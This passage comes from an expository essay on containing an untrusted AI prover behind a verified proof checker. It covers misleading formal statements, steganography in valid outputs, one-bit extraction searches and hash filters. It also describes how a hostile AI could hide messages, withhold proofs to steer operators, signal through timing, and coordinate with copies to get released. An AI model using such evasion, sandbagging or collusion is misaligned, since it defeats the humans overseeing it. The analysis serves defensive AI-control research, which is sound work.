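The theorem also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche relies on. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now comes with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs all four.

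Verified checking is fast enough for large proofs. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds with eight threads. When Alpöge published the Riemann proof, people rushed to check it with con-leche. But De Moura expects that current methods won't handle the libraries of more than a billion lines that some Lean users have proposed. A box would have to limit submissions to a length that its slowest checker can handle.

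### Statements that say less than they seem to

A perfect checker can still confirm the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might formalise the main part of it like this:

for every even n ≥ 6, there are primes p and q with p + q − n = 0.

This statement would express Goldbach's conjecture in ordinary arithmetic, but it doesn't in Lean, whose natural numbers include no negative numbers. When a subtraction would give a negative answer, Lean gives 0. If n is 20, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition because 3 + 3 − 20 comes out as 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards, so the statement is easy to prove, and a proof of it is not evidence for Goldbach's conjecture.

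Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misleading statement of this kind, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof. In a separate test, the pair 3 and 3 had the right sum for only one of 999,998 even numbers. The kernels made no mistake, because the statement they checked was true.

A formal statement can also claim more than the theorem it is meant to express. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A natural-looking Lean version allows a, b and c to be 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false. A box would answer 0 every time, and people might conclude that the theorem was too hard for the prover. The weak version of Goldbach is more dangerous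 because people may act on the 1.

#### How often text and code disagree

The Xena post looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, and some of the code covered an intermediate result instead. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* checked the 26 Lean files from its own website. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

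These figures measure how often a description goes beyond the code behind it, not how often an expert who carefully formalises one question gets it wrong. A box's operators need the second rate, which should depend heavily on the question. Anyone who knows Lean can check a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though Anthropic's formal proof of it runs to 13 million lines. But a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

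The classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is another hard case. The company Axiom produced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The author thought the strongest evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably make the classification false. That reasoning fails when a wrong definition makes a theorem easier to prove, as with Goldbach. If operators let an untrusted prover write the definitions, it could choose what the question means.

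Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical text faithfully in general, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't follow the argument in the accompanying paper. A box needs only a correct statement of the theorem, which people can write by hand. It doesn't need a faithful translation of a written argument, because nobody will read one.

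#### Comparing the proof with the question

A tool called Comparator prevents the prover from substituting an easier theorem. People write the intended statement in a separate "challenge" file, and Comparator confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only the permitted axioms. The Lean manual recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious. Comparator would perform much the same check in Alice's box.

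Comparator can't check whether the challenge file matches what its authors meant. They have to check this themselves by reading the file and trying examples. Working through the Goldbach statement at n = 20 would have exposed the problem. Two experts could also formalise the question separately and use Lean to check a proof that their versions are equivalent, although both might make the same mistake.

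### How people checked two AI-written proofs

#### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) in the obvious way takes about n³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with a formal version in Lean.

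Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, read the challenge file and found it short and clear. The file defines a program as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the result to equal the matrix product exactly. It then defines the exponent and states that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide).

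Maier also found differences between the paper and the Lean version. The paper's main theorem allows programs to divide, while the Lean version doesn't. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite fields can avoid division without changing it. The Lean theorem also omits the paper's lower bound on the number of multiplications and divisions for every matrix size.

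Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of the 257,771-line proof. The proof passed checks by two kernels and used only Lean's three standard axioms. The auditors also examined a consequence about circuits that test whether a list contains repeats. OpenAI had proved a minimum size for a special kind of network, and the auditors formally extended the result to ordinary circuits. They then proved that some circuits meeting their definition can perform the test. Without that check, the theorem might have been true only because no such circuits existed.

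Several researchers had already confirmed half of the result, that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, by proving it again after OpenAI published the faster multiplication method in October. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method for other researchers. An error in the Lean statement could hardly have affected the researchers' proofs, because they worked from the ordinary mathematical definition.

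#### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives this example:

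f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes the value by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. By symmetry, x₂ also has an influence of 0.02.

The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, up to a constant factor, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree. This bound doesn't depend on the number of bits. If the conjecture is true, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than classical computers.

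PSI's research system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the formal version. The definitions behind this theorem are elementary, so experts can compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture much more easily than they could for the finite simple groups.

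Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had understood the argument. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) writes out the argument for other researchers, with a simpler presentation that gives a weaker power of v/d. The paper guards against errors in both the checker and the formal statement because it proves the conjecture as mathematicians ordinarily state it.

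The operators of a box couldn't get this second kind of evidence. They could read the challenge file, test the definitions and run several kernels, but they would have no argument to give to experts.

### When "provable" means "true"

If the checker and the statement are both correct, a 1 from Alice's box shows that the theorem follows from the axioms of ZF. To conclude that the theorem is true, we must also assume that those axioms are sound, meaning that they never lead to a false conclusion. This is a stronger assumption than consistency, which means only that the axioms don't contradict one another.

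Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows how a consistent theory can prove something false. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "ZF is inconsistent" doesn't create a contradiction. The enlarged theory then proves the false statement that ZF contains a contradiction, and a flawless checker for that theory would output 1 for that statement.

If ZF is consistent, we can trust its proofs of some important conjectures. Suppose ZF proved Goldbach's conjecture, but some even number greater than 2 was not the sum of two primes. ZF can carry out the finite calculation that shows this, so it would also prove the conjecture false and would be inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to any claim that every whole number passes a test a computer can finish. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form of this kind.

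The enlarged theory above can, however, prove false claims that a particular program will eventually stop. It proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will find one and stop, when in fact it would run forever. Questions with short certificates avoid this problem because the checker tests the certificate directly and needs no axioms about infinite sets.

Lean doesn't use ZF. One of its three axioms is a form of the axiom of choice, which ZF leaves out, so a Lean proof doesn't automatically show that a theorem is provable in ZF. Con-leche's correctness proof connects Lean to set theory, but the set theory it uses must also be consistent.

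Mathematicians have worked with ZF for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that none is easy to find. A much stronger prover might find one they had missed, and could then prove any statement. The operators could test for this by asking it to prove that 0 = 1, but a hostile prover that could do so would have reason to withhold the proof.

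## Getting a long answer out one bit at a time

Operators can learn from a verified 1 that a proof or design exists, but they usually want the proof or design itself. They can't safely read the one the prover submitted, because the prover may have picked it from many valid solutions to send a message.

### Messages inside valid answers

Steganography means hiding a message in the free choices of an otherwise valid output. Suppose a proof has 100 places where the prover could write either a + b or b + a. Every combination is valid, so the prover can hide 100 bits, or about 12 letters of text at 8 bits per letter. If each line of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis had one such choice, the proof could carry about 2 megabytes, enough text for several novels.

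Prose leaves even more room to hide information. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) presents Calgacus, a method that uses a language model to hide one text inside another plausible text of equal length.

Searching outputs for hidden messages is not a reliable defence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capable adversary can hide a message in text that a language model rates as probable, so a filter that flags improbable text would miss it. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes a scheme with a proof of secrecy that can hide almost as many bits as the model's entropy, a measure of how much choice the model's probabilities leave. Reading such a message requires knowing the code, but the reader could be another AI built later. Designers of boxes therefore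 try to remove the model's choices about what to output.

### The first solution in alphabetical order

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano keeps the one-bit filter and asks many questions through it. The operators first ask whether the prover can find a solution one bit long, then two bits, and so on until the filter reports a success. They then ask whether a solution of that length begins with 0. If not, it must begin with 1. They fix that bit and do the same for each remaining one. The result is the shortest solution, or the first in alphabetical order (0 before 1) if several are equally short.

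Suppose the only valid solutions are 1011, 1101 and 01101. The shortest have four bits. No four-bit solution begins with 0, so the first bit is 1. One begins with 10, so the second bit can be 0. None begins with 100, so the third bit is 1. Since 1010 isn't a solution, the answer is 1011. The prover has to show the checker a full solution for each "yes", but people outside see only the verdicts.

The prover can still spoil the search by withholding a proof. If it had submitted nothing when the operators asked about 10, they would have ended up with 1101. Christiano tried to prevent this with rewards and punishments and failed, but the operators don't need them if the prover must also prove each "no" with an interactive proof like those described earlier.

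*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* expresses the whole search as one instruction: output the alphabetically first of the shortest certificates. This problem is in PSPACE, so it has an interactive proof. Only one output satisfies the instruction, so the prover must either produce it or fail.

For hard theorems, this may demand too much of the prover. A reader of Christiano's post suggested asking for a proof of the theorem together with a proof that no shorter one exists. Christiano replied that a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but very probably couldn't show that their proof was the shortest. Without certified no-answers, the search finds only the first solution this particular prover can find and is willing to submit. Christiano admitted that it is hard to define precisely what it means for the AI to have no influence over which solution this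 is.

### The smallest divisor of 91

For some problems, a "no" is as easy to check as a "yes". Suppose the operators want the smallest divisor of 91 greater than 1. They can find it by narrowing the range:

| Question | Answer | What the prover shows the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a divisor from 2 to 5? | No | 91 = 7 × 13, and both factors are prime |
| Is there a divisor from 2 to 7? | Yes | 7 divides 91 |
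| Is there a divisor from 2 to 6? | No | 91 = 7 × 13, and both factors are prime |

The answer is therefore 7. The factorisation proves each "no" because every whole number greater than 1 has only one factorisation into primes, apart from order. Any divisor greater than 1 is a product of some of those primes, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them. The checker only has to multiply 7 by 13 and confirm that both are prime, and there are fast primality tests even for very large numbers.

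The same method works when the factors are hard to find. In September 2026, a record factorisation of an 896-bit number took the equivalent of about 11,000 days on a single graphics processor, but a checker can confirm the result almost at once. The number is the product of two primes, so the smaller has at most 448 bits, and getting it out of a box would take about 448 questions if each one halved the search range. The prover chooses none of those bits, because the number determines its prime factors.

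### Eighty questions for a trillion symbols

Christiano's basic search takes about two questions per bit, one for each length it tries and one for each bit of the solution. A trillion-bit proof would take about two trillion questions. At ten minutes each, they would take about 38 million years.

The operators can find the length much faster by repeatedly halving the range, as in the search for the divisor of 91. A trillion is about 2^40, so this takes about 40 questions. Christiano proposed adding random constraints until only one solution is left, then releasing it whole, to avoid asking about every bit separately.

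To make a constraint, the operators toss a coin for each position in the solution to decide whether to include it. They toss once more to decide whether the included bits must have an even or an odd sum. Suppose the tosses select positions 1 and 3 and require an even sum. Then 1011 passes, because 1 + 1 = 2, but 1101 fails, because 1 + 0 = 1.

Each solution has a 50% chance of passing such a constraint, so each constraint halves the number of solutions on average. Whether one solution passes gives no information about whether another does, because the two differ in at least one position and a coin flip determines whether that position counts. The operators search for the largest number of constraints that a solution can satisfy at once. This number can be anything up to about a trillion, so the search takes another 40 questions. At ten minutes each, all 80 questions take a little over 13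 hours.

The method goes back to Vazirani and Valiant (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*. A short proof by Trevisan (2010), in *The Valiant-Vazirani Theorem*, shows how often it leaves exactly one solution. Suppose there are at least 2^k solutions but fewer than 2^(k+1), and the operators add k + 2 random constraints:

1. Any particular solution passes them all with probability 1/2^(k+2).
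2. If it does, each of the others still has a 1/2^(k+2) chance of passing. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) others, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 1/2.
3. Each solution is therefore the only survivor with probability at least 1/2^(k+3).
4. Two solutions can't both be the only survivor, so these probabilities add up. With at least 2^k solutions, the total is at least 1/8.

The operators can try again with new constraints. After 35 tries, the chance that at least one try has left a single solution is about 99%.

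By the same steps, each solution's chance of being the only survivor lies between 1/2^(k+3) and 1/2^(k+2), so none is more than twice as likely as another. The operators therefore get a roughly random solution rather than the alphabetically first one. Eighty yes-or-no answers cannot single out one proof from all those a trillion bits long, so the final message has to carry nearly all the information, and coin flips have to determine which solution it contains.

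If two different solutions pass all the constraints, the prover can choose between them, so the operators should ask whether a second solution exists before releasing anything. A "yes" is easy to check, because the prover can submit both solutions. But a hostile prover would prefer to hide the second one, so the operators need a certified "no". Christiano's post only outlines this method, and its figure of 80 covers the two searches but not the retries or the checks for a second solution.

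### When many answers are equally correct

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes online as davidad, has suggested a series of measures for problems with less tidy solutions. The first measures apply to cases that leave no room for a hidden message, and the last apply to cases where designers can only limit the message's length.

#### Unique answers

The easiest problems are those with a single correct answer that the prover can prove is unique. For example, a box could release a number's complete prime factorisation, with the primes in increasing order, because no other list would pass the checker.

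Cryptographers have proved a similar result about encryption programs that someone has secretly replaced. In many encryption methods, each message carries a random number, often 128 bits long, that anyone can read. A spy's version of the program could put an encrypted copy of the user's key there instead, and it would still look random to the user. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) call this "the danger of choice" in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*.

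One remedy is an encryption method that makes no random choices, so that only one coded message will decrypt correctly at each point in a conversation. If the spy's program must produce messages that decrypt correctly, its output has to match the honest program's exactly, and even the spy can't tell the two apart. The theorem doesn't cover timing, so the program could still signal by delaying its messages.

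#### Normal forms

Some answers differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the order of items in a list. A trusted program can remove these differences by converting every answer to a standard version, called a normal form. For example, the order of a list of 100 different items can carry about 525 bits, and sorting the list removes them.

In *Tamper-Evident, History-Independent, Subliminal-Free Data Structures on PROM Storage*, Molnar, Kohno and colleagues designed a memory for voting machines on this principle. They assumed the machine's main software might be malicious and try to reveal how people voted through the way it stored their ballots. In one of their designs, a small trusted module adds each new ballot to a sorted list, writes out the whole list again and erases the old copy. Storing ballots in random places would take less space, but a malicious machine could choose places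 that encoded a message and present them as random. They estimated that secure storage would cost less than five cents per voter, even with the extra copying.

In a box, the sorting program must be as trustworthy as the checker. It also removes only the differences its designers know about. For example, sorting the steps of a proof doesn't stop a prover from hiding a message in its choice of which steps to include.

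#### Access by query

Normalising a large computer program may be too difficult, so Dalrymple suggests keeping the program inside the box and letting people use it without seeing it. For example, people who ask for a sorting program can send in a list of numbers and receive the sorted list. Every correct sorting program returns the same result, so a message hidden in the code stays inside.

The operators must allow only queries that have the same answer for all equivalent programs, and Dalrymple wants a proof that each query meets this condition. A query about the program's length would fail this condition, because the prover could have chosen the length to carry a message.

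#### A limit on the number of different answers

For most practical problems, correct solutions also differ in what they do. Two bridge designs may both meet the specification but use different materials. For such problems, Dalrymple proposes proving an upper limit on the number of solutions that behave differently from one another. If there are at most 1,024, the prover's choice among them carries at most 10 bits.

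Dalrymple suggested that a leak of perhaps 2 bits a day might be acceptable. If the AI can coordinate its messages, then at a base rate of one in a million, the counting bound would offer no protection after ten days.

#### Random choice among correct answers

When there are too many different answers for a limit to be useful, Dalrymple's last suggestion is entropy regularisation, which pushes the AI to spread its choices widely over the correct behaviours. The AI would choose using certified random numbers, and the designers would try to prove that its choices stay close to a reference distribution at the centre of all the correct behaviours. Dalrymple suggested using GFlowNets for this, neural networks that learn to sample varied outputs with probability proportional to a score, but had not worked out all the details.

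The proposed measure of closeness, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average, so like mutual information it gives weaker protection than a limit on the number of answers. Reducing the leak also takes computing time. One commenter in the discussion with Dalrymple expected that designers might reduce the leak to around one bit per sentence. At that rate, an AI could smuggle out 1,000 bits in 1,000 sentences, which is enough for a short message but not a gigabyte of data.

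Rinberg and colleagues built a working system that checks a model's random choices. It is designed to defend against attackers who take over a company's servers and hide the model's stolen weights (the numbers that define it) in its replies. A language model normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Their system fixes the random numbers in advance, and a separate trusted computer works out which word the model should have picked. The two computers sometimes disagree because of small differences in their arithmetic, so an attacker can still hide a little information. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to below 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

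As Rinberg and colleagues note, this defence doesn't work against a model that leaks its weights as part of its intended behaviour. A hostile AI in a box poses the same problem. It can put the message into the probabilities themselves, and the trusted computer would then confirm that the model had run correctly.

### A random filter on the answers

Dalrymple's measures require the designers to understand how the correct answers differ. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes a cruder method, which needs only a program that can test whether an answer is acceptable. Fischer notes that the program doesn't have to be a formal proof checker and could even be a large language model.

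Let S be the set of acceptable outputs and D the dangerous outputs among them. The operators randomly choose a hash function, which here is a rule that gives every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1. They accept an output only if it belongs to S and its number is 0. Any particular output has a 1/m chance of getting 0. The chance that at least one dangerous output does so is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

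P(a dangerous output survives) ≤ |D|/m.

The average number of acceptable outputs that survive is |S|/m. The hash function also has to treat any two outputs independently, as the random constraints above do; 40 of those constraints together make a suitable filter with m = 2^40. Independence in pairs keeps the variance of the number of survivors below |S|/m. For no output to survive, that number would have to fall short of its average by |S|/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of this is at most the variance divided by the square of the shortfall, so

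P(no acceptable output survives) < m/|S|.

Suppose there are 2^60 acceptable outputs, of which 2^20 are dangerous. With m = 2^40, a dangerous output survives with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million, and about 2^20 acceptable outputs remain. Other filters strike a different balance:

| The filter keeps one output in | Chance that a dangerous one survives, at most | Acceptable outputs left, on average | Chance that none is left, below |
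|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 1 (no guarantee) | 2^40 | 2^−40 |
| 2^30 | 2^−10 | 2^30 | 2^−30 |
| 2^40 | 2^−20 | 2^20 | 2^−20 |
| 2^50 | 2^−30 | 2^10 | 2^−10 |
| 2^58 | 2^−38 | 4 | 1/4 |

The AI must know the hash function to find an output that passes. It can still choose among the 2^20 outputs that pass, and that choice carries about 20 bits. The result agrees with the counting bound. A random acceptable output is dangerous with probability 2^−40, and 20 bits of choice can multiply this by at most 2^20. If the operators make m nearly as large as |S|, only about one output passes, so the AI has almost no choice and the method is close to a quantilizer.

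#### Setting the filter

The operators have to choose m without knowing the size of either set. Fischer suggests estimating |S| from similar, easier problems with known solutions, but concedes that it isn't clear how to choose m in practice. If the AI gives no answer, the operators may be tempted to lower m and try again. A hostile AI could exploit this by withholding an answer until the filter is loose enough for a dangerous one to pass. In the example, no guarantee remains once m has fallen to 2^20.

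The operators should also put outputs into a normal form before filtering them. Suppose the format allows a 60-bit comment that has no effect on the design. Each dangerous design then comes in 2^60 versions, and a filter that keeps one in 2^40 will let through about 2^20 versions of each. An AI could get a dangerous design past the filter just by rewriting the comment.

Removing such padding makes the AI's task harder, because it can no longer adjust a good design until it passes. If it had to produce and test acceptable designs one at a time, it would need about 2^40 attempts, or 35,000 years at one per second. In the question-and-answer version of *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer suggests that a looser filter might be enough for an AI of limited ability. Some dangerous outputs would pass, but they might be too hard for the AI to find. This assumes that, as the filter tightens,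 the difficulty of finding useful outputs doesn't grow faster than the difficulty of finding dangerous ones, an assumption Fischer had not explored in detail.

### Whether dangerous answers are rare

The small figure of 2^20 dangerous outputs depends on Fischer's assumption that an answer must be highly optimised to serve a hidden purpose. If a hidden plan required 40 specific yes-or-no choices, about one acceptable output in 2^40 would contain it by chance, as in the example.

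This reasoning suits deliberate sabotage. One commenter worried that an AI could write a program with a backdoor that worked only when a particular piece of valid code combined with a subtle compiler bug and a hardware timing fault. Fischer replied that such backdoors should be very rare among valid programs, so a random filter would probably remove them.

Gwern's objection, which included the two-database example, is that a plan can cause harm through what it leaves out. A website meant to hide its location will reveal it unless its builders take extensive precautions, so almost any plan that doesn't concentrate on secrecy will fail, even if no one optimised it to be insecure.

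A random filter can't reduce this kind of risk, because it removes the same share of secure and insecure plans. If one acceptable plan in ten is insecure, about 105,000 of the 2^20 remaining plans will be insecure, and a hostile AI can pick one of them. Even if the filter leaves only one plan, that plan has a 10% chance of being insecure.

Another commenter doubted that dangerous outputs are rare among answers to the most ambitious requests. Some people hope to use an untrusted AI for a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The commenter argued that most such acts involve technology that could easily be used to take over the world, but thought the method looked very useful for smaller tasks.

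Fischer and Gwern argued from examples, and neither measured how often acceptable plans are insecure. Operators could estimate this by studying a random sample of plans. If 10% of plans share a flaw, a sample of 50 has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. When operators recognise a flaw, they can add a test for it to the specification. But in Gwern's example, they read dozens of plans without noticing that none of them set a password.

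Christiano accepted the same limitation in 2010. If the prover can't withhold answers, the search prevents it from picking an unusually harmful solution, but a typical solution may still be harmful. His example was that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. The alphabetical search may even do worse than a random choice, because it selects the shortest plan that meets the specification, and a precaution that nobody thought to require would make the plan longer.

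## What the AI can still choose: silence, timing and coordination

The searches in the last section work as intended only if the prover submits the solutions it finds. In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, Fischer calls the prover's freedom to withhold solutions a "potentially fatal obstacle" to using such a box.

### Steering people by failing

Suppose a team wants a better battery and has ranked eight possible chemistries. It asks, for each chemistry in turn, whether some design meets the specification, and it starts building when it gets the first 1. If all eight chemistries have a design, a cooperative prover succeeds on the first question. A hostile prover can deliberately fail the first four questions and succeed on the fifth, so the team builds the fifth battery. The output contains no false 1, but the prover has picked one project out of eight, which is a 3-bit choice.

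The prover can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. If only the second and seventh chemistries have designs, it can steer the team to the second, the seventh or none. It can therefore choose among fewer records than the 2^T count suggests. If the operators fix twenty questions in advance and only six have a provable "yes", the prover can choose among 64 records rather than about a million. But the operators don't know beforehand how many questions have a provable "yes".

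Repeated failures can also lead people to accept weaker guarantees. An engineer might ask for a proof that a control program always keeps a reactor at least 50 degrees below its limit. After several 0s, the engineer might settle for 5 degrees and get a 1. The weaker guarantee is true, but a prover that could have proved the stronger one has led the engineer to accept a smaller safety margin by withholding the proof.

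### Reporting at a fixed moment

A prover that can choose when to succeed can also signal through its timing. Christiano's rule of always reporting after exactly ten minutes prevents this. The rule also makes stalling ineffective, which addresses a concern raised by a reader of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that an AI with no solution would stall for as long as possible.

In Fischer's version of the rule, the operators treat a late answer as a refusal and release nothing early. They need to do both, because an early or a late answer would reveal when the prover finished.

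The operators also have to keep to the deadline when the output is 0. If they give the prover another ten minutes, it can choose the period in which to succeed. With up to seven extensions there are nine possible results (success in one of eight periods, or no success), which can carry a little over 3 bits. Each extension is in effect a new question, and the operators should count it as one.

### Christiano's rewards and punishments

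Operators can fix the timing problem because they control the clock. They don't control what the prover submits, so Christiano tried to give it a reason to submit every proof it could find. The argument in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* goes as follows:

1. Each question goes to a fresh AI, which makes a single decision.
2. The filter accepts only valid proofs, so the AI can't falsely claim success. The only way it can be dishonest is to fail when it could have succeeded.
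3. The operators reward the AI if the filter accepts its proof and punish it otherwise. They can credibly commit to this, because there are only two outcomes and they are willing to follow through on both.
4. The AI cares more about this reward than about anything it could bring about later by failing.
5. An AI that can find a proof will therefore submit it.

In the story, the reward is freedom in another world and the punishment is destruction. In Christiano's realistic version, the AI's goal is for someone to press a reward button before anyone presses a punishment button. The operators can press either button without letting the AI out. The AI may also have the goal of destroying humanity, as long as that goal is weaker.

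Some AIs will get impossible tasks, such as finding a one-bit proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the operators will punish them whatever they do. One reader feared that these AIs would go on strike. Christiano answered that a strike would have no effect, since the filter reports a failure whatever such an AI sends.

Christiano saw a danger in the fourth step. An AI might accept punishment if it had helped a future AI escape and trusted that AI to press its reward button many times. The AI therefore had to care about which button was pressed first. The commenter jimrandomh accepted the logic but doubted that builders could guarantee such a goal, because an AI that took over might find some way to undo its punishment. Yudkowsky objected that boxing an AI is a different topic from what people can do once they know how to write stable goals.

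### How copies can coordinate without communicating

Yudkowsky also disputed the assumption that each AI decides independently. He argued that the AIs might predict one another and cooperate without exchanging any messages.

If someone enters 37 × 48 on two identical calculators in separate rooms, both will show 1,776. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display knows what is on the other. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* applies the same idea to programs that make decisions. If two programs always give the same output for the same input, choosing one program's output for a given input also determines the other's. An AI that knows its copies face the same decision can therefore treat it as a choice between all of them submitting and all of them withholding.

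The AIs don't have to be exact copies to coordinate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models agents in parts of the universe that can never affect each other. One agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere cooperate too, and all of them can gain from this even if they value different things.

The boxed AIs also need to settle on the same plan. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock, because each expects the other to think of it. Such a choice is called a Schelling point. The commenter jsteinhardt suggested that the AIs could use the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message. Each AI would fail until the operators' search reached that proof.

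Another commenter, nshepperd, explained why AIs with different goals might join in. Suppose one wants paperclips, another staples and a third buckets. They could all withhold harmless proofs and submit only a proof whose hidden message leads people to release an AI that serves a compromise among their goals. Each would get fewer of the objects it wants than if it ruled alone, but more than if it stayed in the box.

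### The bargain that undid the scheme

In 2010 Christiano replied that such a plan offers nothing to an AI that the operators have already punished. jimrandomh made the point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by both cooperating than by both betraying each other. If each boxed AI cares most about avoiding punishment, two AIs are better off both submitting than both withholding, because the operators will punish any AI that withholds. The AIs are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and even perfect copies, certain to act alike, would submit.

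About two years later, Wei Dai asked whether Christiano still believed this in light of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In that puzzle, an AI that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because the digit is odd, a powerful being has given the AI a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants only staples would have received a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staples AI now asks the paperclip AI to hand over control.

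Before anyone calculated the digit, both AIs would have agreed to such a trade. Each had an even chance of getting 10^10 of its favourite objects without the trade, and an even chance of getting 10^20 with it. Once the paperclip AI knows the digit, handing over control gains it nothing. The puzzle is whether it should hand over control anyway because it would have agreed to the trade beforehand, even though it never actually did.

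Wei Dai suggested that boxed AIs might commit to cooperating before they have found a proof, while they don't know whether they will be winners or losers. Suppose the operators start 100 AIs, give each a question and judge them one at a time, and one question in ten has a solution. If every AI submits any proof it finds, each has a 10% chance of a reward. Now suppose that ten failures in a row would lead people to release an ally of the AIs, which would reward the other 90 before anyone judged them. If the AIs plan for the first ten to submit nothing, an AI that doesn't yet know its question or its place in the queue has a 90% chance of a reward. It prefers this plan even if it cares only about which of its own buttons someone presses first. But if it turns out to be among the first ten and finds a proof, it has to give up a guaranteed reward.

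Christiano replied that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that the scheme doesn't work. A note in the post points to remarks by Wei Dai and cousin_it. In 2010, cousin_it described AIs that reason about the many worlds that might exist outside their boxes and act on their guesses, for example by conspiring with AIs they have never met. Another commenter doubted that a real AI could learn so much from its own source code without unlimited memory and time.

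In his other note, Christiano points out a more general gap, that nobody knows how to prove what a rational agent will do. An AI whose goal is to have its reward button pressed might still refuse to earn the reward, because it concludes that it may be a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated AI refuses.

These objections don't show that AIs would withhold proofs. For the bargain to work, the AIs would have to settle on one plan, predict how people would react to a run of failures, and keep to the deal even when they lose everything by doing so. But Christiano needed a guarantee, and rewards and punishments don't provide one.

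### Goals that leave nothing to trade

Some assumptions about the AIs' goals would prevent the bargain:

- **Each AI cares only about a short, fixed period.** An ally that takes over next month then has nothing to offer. In the example with 100 AIs, the operators could also judge all of them at once, before acting on any result. A search can't work that way, because each question depends on the earlier answers.
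- **The AIs' goals are directly opposed.** If one AI's gain is always another's equal loss, two AIs have nothing to trade. Merely different goals, such as paperclips and staples, leave room for a compromise. With three or more AIs, some of them could still combine against the rest.
- **Each AI considers only what its own action causes.** It would then give no weight to what its copies do. This doesn't remove the fear of being in a simulation, since a simulated AI's action could cause something in the real world.
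- **No later AI can find out what the boxed AI wanted.** A future ally couldn't then repay it. Christiano could think of ways to erase this information only by running the AI on a quantum computer, and considered them impractical.

All but the last are claims about the AI's motives, which a proof checker was supposed to make irrelevant.

### An oracle that forgets every answer

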